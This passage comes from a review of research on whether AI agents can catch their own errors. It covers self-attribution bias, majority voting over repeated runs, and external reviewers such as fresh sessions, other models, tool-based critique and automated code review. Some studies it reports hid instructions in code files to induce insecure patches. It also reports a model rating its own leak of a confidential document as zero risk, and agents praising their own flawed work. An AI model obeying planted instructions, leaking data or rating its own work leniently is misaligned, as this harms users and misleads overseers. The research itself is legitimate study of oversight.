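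Tsui also changed the internal activity of two small models to resemble the activity seen when an error came from a user. On school maths, a moderate change raised one model's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" seemed to work through a different mechanism, because it barely moved the models' activity in that direction.

Tsui chose the errors behind the 64.5% figure, and many were easy to spot, so the figure doesn't measure the share of correctable errors that models miss in ordinary use. Tsui also tested errors that three small models had made themselves and had failed to correct. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, wherever they appeared in the conversation.

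The position of the error also changes what the model has to do next. If the error is in its own reply, the model can stop, but if it is in a user's message, the model must write a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of apparent authorship.

### Naming an error and getting the right answer

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried a similar change within a longer piece of reasoning. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some versions, they also repeated the false step as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

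With the most effective placement, the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the false step rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 settings. In the maths test, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false step when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 86.7% of runs when the step also appeared as a memory entry. Each setting had only 30 problems.

Repeating the false step also pointed the model towards it, whereas an agent mid-run usually doesn't know which step to suspect. Chen and colleagues tested this on one model and found that setting the claim apart explained some of the improvement, but the change of role explained more. Their method can't find an error by itself because they had to know the error in advance.

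It also didn't improve the final answers. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. On school maths with planted errors, these models reached the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so far more often, in 42.7% of cases on school maths and 81.9% on harder problems.

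A silent recovery is enough for a maths question with one final answer, but it is less safe for an agent whose later steps draw on the record. If the coding agent fixed the invoice calculation but left a note calling the bug a display fault, it could later return to that wrong explanation.

### Rating a code patch in its own conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic kind of review in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had models write patches for software problems from SWE-bench and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The project's own tests showed which patches worked.

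The same model rated its patches either in the same reply as the patch, in a later reply with the patch still in the model's earlier turn, or in a new context where the patch appeared in a user's message.

In the new context, the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99, which means it would rank a failing patch above a working one about 1 time in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 times in 100) when the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 times in 100) when the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it.

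The ratings rose mainly for patches that didn't work, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. When the model rated another model's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so in this test the format caused the problem only when the model rated its own work.

The researchers also hid instructions in code files to induce models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it followed from the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 just after leaking it. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

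Explicitly telling models who had written the work had little effect. In a new context, a model's average ratings of a patch typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 whether the researchers said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or said nothing about its author. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found a similarly small effect across 40 model versions, which rated an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them. In a matched test of 34 versions, every model corrected every wrong answer under either label.

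This helps explain why Xiao and Yu found no difference in how often agents switched when the same dead-end notes were described as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's. Their test changed only the stated author. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), by contrast, says that research agents tend to reinforce their earlier choices, and links this tendency to having their own actions in the history. It proposes making the most vulnerable judgements separately, but does not claim that every kind of agent is affected.

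A developer therefore can't expect much from telling a model to imagine that someone else wrote its code. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. This doesn't contradict the small blind spots Tsui measured in reasoning models, because Tsui tested whether models could fix an error planted in their reply, while Khullar and colleagues had them judge their own finished work.

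The drop in AUROC is modest, and 0.89 is still far better than guessing. The effect was weaker and less consistent for answers to ordinary questions than for code. The tests used short, simple exchanges with models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how strong the bias would be after a hundred steps.

### Accepting a correction

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for the same kind of favouritism and didn't find it. Four mid-sized models wrote drafts that had to follow simple rules, such as using only capital letters. A program identified drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix each one.

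The model that had written the draft then saw the edit in the same conversation and decided whether to accept it. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation. Across 85 drafts, the models that had written them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The gap could easily be due to chance, and if models tended to defend their own writing, we would expect the models that wrote the drafts to reject more good edits, not fewer.

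This result fits the evidence from Khullar and colleagues better than it first appears to, because their models had to find the fault themselves, whereas these models only had to accept a specific correction. A model can overlook a broken rule in its draft and still agree to a fix that someone else proposes. That would match the survey by Kamoi and colleagues, in which finding errors was the main difficulty.

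The comparison also has weaknesses that could hide some favouritism. The fresh reviewers came from different model families and varied widely in strictness, rejecting 8.8% of the edits to one family's drafts and 43.6% of those to another's. The models that wrote the drafts all rejected about 15%. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of less than about 13 percentage points. All the edits were good, so a model that accepted every suggestion would have looked like an excellent judge.

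When authors rejected an edit, they gave a specific objection in 38 of 39 cases, such as that adding a name would spoil a limerick's rhyme, rather than just saying they preferred the original. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what drives a model's decision, but these don't suggest that the authors rejected edits just to defend their own work.

### Where the likeness to people fails

A harness can delete an agent's context or copy only the work into a new session, whereas a doctor can't forget having made a diagnosis in order to judge it afresh. Khullar and colleagues did this when they had the same model rate the same patch with and without its history. Ye saved a session and continued it in three different ways, which is also impossible with people. A person stuck on a wrong idea usually needs a colleague's fresh view, but an agent may need only a second copy of the same model.

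Deleting the context also removes what the agent has learned. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, valid experience raised success from 63% to 100% when the documentation was incomplete.

Saving notes for the next session keeps useful knowledge but can also pass on mistakes. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files that agents wrote recorded an outdated field or value. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it stayed in the conversation, and still lowered it by 20 to 30 points when agents received it through notes or saved scripts.

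A fresh copy also keeps its habits from training. In one of the calendar tests, new agents succeeded in every run where January was month 1 but in only 40% of runs where it was month 0. A copy of the coding agent with no history might therefore misread the bug report in the same way, because the original agent had little history to influence it when it misread the report.

Such habits can be easier to change in a model than in a person. Training one small model on a few thousand examples removed most of its blind spot, while teaching medical students about bias did not reduce their errors in Sherbino's trial.

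A pause can also help an agent only if something happens during it, such as the harness adding an instruction, fetching new evidence or removing part of the history. Otherwise, the language model does no work between calls and its context stays the same. A tired doctor, by contrast, may see a case differently after a night's sleep, partly because the first idea has faded.

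## Whether agreement among repeated samples can replace review

A system can also check an agent's work without a reviewer by running the task several times and comparing the results. This can catch errors that vary from run to run, but not an error that recurs in every run. An agent could easily misread a bug report the same way each time, because every run starts from the same report and the same model.

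### How voting works

Self-consistency takes the most common answer from several samples. The model's reasoning varies between samples because it chooses words with some randomness, but only the final answers count as votes.

The original experiments in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* used 40 samples per question. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A system can instead use disagreement as a warning, returning an answer only if enough samples agree and flagging the question if they don't.

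Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. With five samples, the majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If each sample independently has a probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote of five samples is correct about 68% of the time when *p* is 0.6 and about 32% when *p* is 0.4. With 25 samples, the figures are about 85% and 15%. Voting therefore makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is correct.

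When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common to win a vote among samples. If a model is right 30% of the time, the right answer can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) gives the opposite example of a model that gives the right answer 20% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and a second wrong answer 30% of the time. There is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 samples is right, but taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the most common wrong answer.

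A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. A model that averages 60% on a test might have a 60% chance of getting each question right, and then voting helps on all of them. Or it might get the same 60% of questions right every time, and then voting changes nothing. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between. If the votes have a correlation of γ, then *n* of them are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

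### Errors that recur in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors than smaller models that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

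The researchers then tested how well four kinds of detector separated wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in meaning among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave to its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
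| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Measuring disagreement worked poorly here largely because these errors are defined as ones on which the samples agree. More surprisingly, asking the model whether its answer was true worked better in seven of the eight comparisons. A simple form of self-critique can therefore provide some information that resampling misses, though it was far from reliable.

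Estimates vary widely for how often models repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its false answers on a reading test. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) grouped samples by meaning rather than exact wording. Across seven sets of questions, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong.

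The 99% figure probably overstates how alike the samples were. It comes from summaries of financial texts, where two paragraphs can have similar wording but differ in one important number. With GPT-5.4, a method that only counted groups did no better than guessing on these summaries (AUROC 0.49). A method that measured finer differences between the samples reached 0.75, so the grouping had hidden some of the disagreement.

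Sampling can also come too late to reveal an error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied false claims in long answers from four small Qwen models. Samples disagreed 28% to 34% less on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a series. Once the first claim is in the text, later samples build on it. Similarly, if a harness resampled the coding agent's next action at step 20, every sample would start from a history that already contained the misreading from step 3. The harness would have to restart the run for the agent to have a chance of reading the report differently.

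Rechecking the same samples often can't correct a wrong majority vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, collected 16 responses from each of three reasoning models to each of 150 competition maths questions. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, but running programs to work out the answer corrected more errors than it introduced.

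### Why voting is harder for agents

Each additional vote requires the agent to repeat its whole run, so three votes take about three times as much compute as one. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be repeated or undone, so the agent can't carry out several versions and then keep the most common one.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) avoids this by using a simulator to predict what each action would return. The agent tries several runs in simulation, the simulator scores their predicted outcomes, and the system selects the run with the best score. In tests with GPT-5.4, success on AppWorld rose from 52.3% with one simulated run to 65.3% with 16. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses a second model to choose among several possible actions at each step. Both methods avoid repeating real actions,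 but they need a judge, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

Agreement is also hard to measure in open-ended work. Two patches can fix the same bug with different code, so five good patches may produce no majority. A system could instead compare how the patches behave on tests, but if the agent wrote the tests, they could contain the same misreading as the patches.

Even with short answers, voting can add little. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four agents each answer 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, searching for documents to do so. The table shows the results of voting over three runs, and of answering only when all three runs agreed.

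| Model | One run | Vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to systematic errors, in which an early wrong action determines the rest of the run. The small number of votes may also limit the gains. In the two-answer example, three votes would raise accuracy only from 60% to about 65%, even if the errors were independent.

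Coding agents showed a similar pattern. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Mehta ran four agents five times each on 50 SWE-bench tasks. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch every time and none passed the project's tests. The same happened on 33 tasks for Llama 4, seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On most tasks, either all five runs succeeded or none did, so a vote among them would change few results.

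Mehta argues that the agents kept repeating the same misreading, because failed patches for one task were much more alike than patches for different tasks. This comparison is weak evidence, since patches for the same task tend to edit the same code whether or not they share a misreading. When GPT-5 had to state its understanding of the bug before its first edit, the share of successful runs rose only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

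### Choosing among finished runs

Zhou and colleagues obtained much larger gains from voting. They ran two search agents on three sets of difficult questions, including GAIA, and compared voting with a small program trained to select the best run. The table gives average accuracy and the share of questions that at least one run answered correctly.

| Runs per question | Vote | Trained selector | At least one right run |
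|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 69.7% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| 8 | 73.8% | 75.3% | 86.1% |
| 16 | 75.5% | 78.6% | 90.9% |

Part of the gain from voting does not come from agreement. Two runs can only agree or tie, yet adding the second run raised accuracy by 5.8 points. This is probably because the system discarded runs that ended without an answer, while the single-run figure included them as wrong answers. On one test, 28% of one agent's runs ended this way. Repeating a run is a good remedy for visible failures, but the coding agent's failure would not be visible.

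With 16 runs, the vote chose a wrong answer on 15.4% of questions even though at least one run had the right one, and the selector recovered about a fifth of that loss. The selector learned from runs labelled right or wrong, and it compares the documents that different runs opened. Without that comparison, its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 72.7%, below the vote. In another method, a language model read the runs and wrote a combined answer. Three versions scored between 68.9% and 77.0%, so this method did not reliably beat the vote.

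Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one successful run by about half. Selecting a result by voting, by having the agent judge each run, or by having it compare runs in pairs succeeded on a smaller share of tasks, and sometimes did worse as the number of runs grew.

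Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as an outside judge, and it generally did worse than the agents judging their own runs. They suggest that models are better at assessing work that resembles their own reasoning. The result is weak evidence against outside reviewers because the scoring favoured lenient judges. The test of individual judgements counted only runs that were right, so a judge that approved everything would have got a perfect score. A model that overrates its own failed patches, as models did in tests by Khullar and colleagues, would lose no points for doing so.

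A judge may also do better with a more useful record of each run. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that briefly summarizes what the agent did in each run, then compares the summaries to select a run.

### When runs settle on the same path

It would help to know whether an agent's runs will all go the same way before they finish. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for early signs of this in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and measured how similar the hidden states were across runs at step 4.

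When the runs' hidden states were more alike, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). The 25% of questions with the most similar states had about a quarter as much variation as the 25% with the least similar. Much of this is because runs that read the same documents tend to behave alike. The similarity of the text the runs had read predicted the variation better (−0.63), and after accounting for it, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. The relationship was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

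The agent behaved about as consistently when it was wrong as when it was right. The similarity score averaged 0.90 for 62 questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for 21 questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. However, some of those 21 answers may have been right but worded differently from the answer key. In a later test with more lenient scoring, the standard agent was right 92.3% of the time on the same 100 questions, which would be impossible if it usually got 21 of them wrong.

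That later test added an instruction at step 3 telling the agent to commit to a strategy. The agent became more consistent, with run lengths varying 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. Accuracy was 90.8% with the commitment instruction, 90.2% with the neutral one and 92.3% with no instruction. Mehta and Datta advise against general use of the instruction because it could strengthen a wrong interpretation.

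### Using disagreement to direct review

Defenders of repeated sampling can accept most of these findings. Unlike self-critique, sampling never prompts a model to reconsider correct work, so it can't lead the model to abandon a right answer. Voting can still replace a right answer with a more common wrong one, but using disagreement only as a warning avoids this. Sampling also needs no judge when the answers are short enough to compare.

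In Mehta's HotpotQA tests, disagreement among an agent's repeated runs predicted errors better than its stated confidence did. Across three models, disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Differences between runs may therefore show that an agent needs help even when its stated confidence does not.

The same tests give a rough idea of how much review this could save. GPT-5's three runs agreed on 55.2% of questions, and 11.9% of those answers were wrong, which is about 6.6% of all questions. The vote was wrong on 19.9% of all questions. A reviewer who checked every disagreement would therefore see about 45% of the questions and about two thirds of the errors. Checking a random 45% would cover fewer than half of the errors.

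Partial runs might reduce the compute this takes. Mehta and Datta used three runs stopped at step 4 to predict which questions would produce variable behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.81. They suggest using these predictions to decide which questions get more samples, evidence gathering or human review, with a separate check before accepting runs that look settled. *GraphACM* (2026), which measures how consistently agents act across runs, likewise warns against using consistency alone to authorise consequential actions.

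The remaining third of GPT-5's errors came from questions on which all three runs agreed. A system that reviewed only disagreements would miss these errors, and it would also miss the coding agent's mistake if every run misread the bug report the same way. Reviewing a random sample of the unanimous runs would at least show how often they are wrong.

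## What makes a reviewer external: a fresh context, another model or new evidence

To catch a mistake that recurs in every run, a reviewer has to differ from the agent. It might work without the conversation that produced the mistake, be a different model, or look at something the agent never saw, such as the finished program running in a browser. Developers often make several of these changes at once and call the result external review. Support is strongest for giving the reviewer new evidence. A different model can catch errors that the first one misses, though models share many of their errors. The evidence for a fresh context alone is mixed.

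### A fresh context

A new session is easy to set up, and Song tested whether it leads to better reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one error made a program that counted business days treat Saturdays as working days.

The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, and a program compared its findings with the list of planted errors. The table shows the revised averages.

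| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

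The scores are low partly because the program counted any real fault that wasn't on the list as a false alarm. The fresh session was reliably better than only one alternative, a second review in the same session. Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance, and that single review caught slightly more of the planted errors.

The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives, but Song had tested only the first of the three runs. In that run, the fresh session scored 37.2% and the single same-session review scored 25.7%. In the second run, the same-session review scored higher, at 28.6% compared with 25.0% for the fresh session.

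The third run of the single same-session review scored only 19.4%. Song later found that the script that wrote its result files contained 92% of the error descriptions word for word, and so could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The revised figures leave this run out. The fresh session appears to beat all three alternatives only when the run is included, so that broader claim depends on records that nobody can verify.

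Even the difference that remained is hard to interpret. For the second review, Song prompted the model to focus on parts it hadn't pointed out before. If the model left out errors it had already reported, its score would have fallen for that reason alone. Many of the fresh-session reviews were also in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. The difference in language could have affected both review quality and the automatic scoring.

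Fresh sessions that received the original request scored lower than those that saw only the work. That gap could also be due to chance, and concluding from it that reviewers shouldn't see the request would be risky. A reviewer could find Song's planted errors by reading the work closely or using general knowledge, but would need the bug report to spot the coding agent's misreading.

Other experiments have found larger benefits. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own patches more accurately in a new context. *DeepPresenter* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's review of its own slides with a review by a critic that did not share its context. Both used Gemini 3 Pro and could see images of the finished slides. Across 300 runs, the critic identified 308 layout faults, such as overlapping elements, while the agent identified 212. For slides that did not display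 properly, the counts were 101 and 43.

These counts don't show how many of the faults were real, so they may partly reflect a stricter critic rather than a more accurate one. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model on runs with the critic's feedback. It scored 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for a version trained on runs without that feedback, so the benefit to the finished slides was small.

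### A different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), an October follow-up, reused the 30 pieces and their planted errors to test reviewers from other companies. These were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One fresh Opus review found 56 of the 150 errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Opus reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference between the pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

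However, GPT-5.4 may have been a stronger reviewer, since it found as many errors in one review as Opus did in two. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces for which both GPT-5.4 reviews were complete, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that could be due to chance. Using a different model was also not enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0% to 27.0%, no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

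The 56.7% is also the highest of several figures. It uses the first Opus run, which found 56 errors; the later runs found 37 and 29. Depending on the runs chosen, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

The better reviewer depended on the type of work. On programs, fresh Opus sessions had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 40.7% to 24.5%. A different model can also lack relevant knowledge, which seemed to cause about 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models. Most of these were false claims that a Claude-specific feature or tool did not exist.

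Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared reviewers on a larger scale, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. One model solved each problem, and another judged whether the solution was correct. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and 75% of the answers that the reviewer accepts are right. A system could approach that 15-percentage-point improvement by generating new answers until the reviewer accepted one.

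Gains were smallest when a model reviewed its own answers, larger when it reviewed other models in its family, such as other Llama models, and largest across families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often the reviewer accepted wrong answers. Some of the cross-family advantage may arise because a strong model reviewing other families will often be checking weaker models, whose answers leave more room for improvement.

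The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

### Errors that different models share

Two models from different companies can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

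Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, switching to another company's model may therefore become less useful for catching the errors that remain.

Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors can mislead a reviewer. They marked other models using one model's answers as the key. That model overrated less accurate models because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error. The effect was often stronger for models from its own company.

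The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often a second model is right when the first is wrong, which matters more for review. Multiple-choice questions also limit every model to the same few plausible wrong answers, so models may share fewer errors in open-ended work.

Shared errors also limit the value of adding more reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. On 5.1% of items, all nine were wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

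*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. It found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed. Between different models, the correlation averaged 0.24, so using different models reduced the overlap in errors but didn't remove it.

People may be more independent reviewers than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, but it suggests that a second model may be a poor substitute for the colleague with a fresh point of view in the nuclear studies.

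### New evidence from tools

A reviewer may also need facts that are neither in the work nor in any model's memory. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft of Song's first paper, and another then found ten problems with the references, including seven entries with made-up or incorrect author names. The first version still attributed figures to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song caught this later by checking every citation against its source.

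Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave a model tools for checking its own answers. For a factual question, the procedure was:

1. The model answers the question from memory.
2. It writes a search query to test the answer, and a search tool returns a short extract from a web page.
3. It uses the extract to explain what, if anything, is wrong with the answer.
4. It writes a corrected answer. The checking and correcting can repeat up to three times.

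For maths problems, the model wrote a program, and the tool ran it and returned the result or an error message. The researchers also tried the procedure without tools, so the model had only its own knowledge. The table shows the share of questions ChatGPT answered correctly. AmbigNQ and TriviaQA contain factual questions, and SVAMP and TabMWP contain maths problems.

| Test | First answer | After critique without the tool | After critique with the tool |
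|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| TabMWP | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

Search produced most of the improvement on the factual questions. On the maths tests, ChatGPT made most of its gains without running the program. This may be because running a program exposes a crash or an absurd result but doesn't show whether the program solves the right problem. An older OpenAI model's score on SVAMP fell from 84.0% to 80.7% whether or not it ran the program.

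Some of the benefit on factual questions may have come simply from access to search, since the first answers relied on memory. When ChatGPT could search while answering, it scored 39.1% on HotpotQA, close to the 40.3% it reached with CRITIC. But on AmbigNQ it scored 52.0% when searching while answering and 62.0% with CRITIC, so searching to test an existing answer seems to have helped more there.

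In CRITIC, the model that wrote the answer also reviewed it, with the answer still in its context. Only the evidence was external, which suggests that new evidence can help without a new reviewer.

The slide experiments by Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this. An agent that writes slides as code can't easily tell from the code that a picture covers a heading. Letting the agents inspect their work, including images of the finished slides, raised the average score from 4.32 to 4.44 with Gemini 3 Pro and from 3.82 to 4.19 with a small model trained for the task.

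### An evaluator that uses the finished application

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that builds complete applications from a short request. A separate evaluator gathers new evidence by using the application in a browser. The account comes from Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*.

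Rajasekaran stopped relying on self-evaluation because agents tended to praise their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where there is no test for whether a page looks good. A separate evaluator was also too generous at first, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the agent critical of its own work.

The first version of the harness for building applications worked as follows:

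1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. Before each stage, the generator, which writes the code, proposes what to build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree.
3. The generator builds that part of the application and checks its own work.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. It also tests the program's internal interfaces and the state of its database.
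5. The evaluator grades the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator receives detailed feedback.

The agreed tests could be quite specific. One stage had 27 criteria for a single part of the application.

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although a wall blocked part of the level and a character could overlap with a platform.

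This was one comparison, judged by the person who built the harness. The harness also had a planner, an agreed list of tests and a far larger budget, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The logs are more direct evidence because they record the evaluator finding specific faults for the generator to fix.

The evaluator needed considerable human help to reach that standard. In early runs, it found real faults, judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, so its standards came partly from a person.

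Stronger models later made parts of the design unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it believed it was running out of context, so an earlier harness restarted it in new sessions with notes about its progress. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts. Opus 4.6 could build an application without dividing the work into stages, so Rajasekaran removed the stages and moved the evaluator's review to the end.

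The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a later test, the revised harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not capture sound. But it could not hear the music, so it was less useful for judging how the music sounded.

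This kind of evaluator might catch the coding agent's mistake if it chose to enter two discount codes and saw that the total was still wrong. But if the agent and the evaluator had already agreed to test only how the page displayed the total, the evaluator could run every agreed test and approve the work.

### Automated code review in use

AI companies now use models to review much of their own code. At OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the model's comments, and that more than 80% of reactions to them were positive.

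The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, but the reviewer can read the whole project and run the code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped a reviewer catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. The model may be slightly worse at reviewing code from its own family. The gap could also reflect differences in the kinds of work that people and agents do, or in how readily authors act on comments.

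Anthropic uses a group of agents to review nearly all its pull requests. They search for faults in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining faults by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

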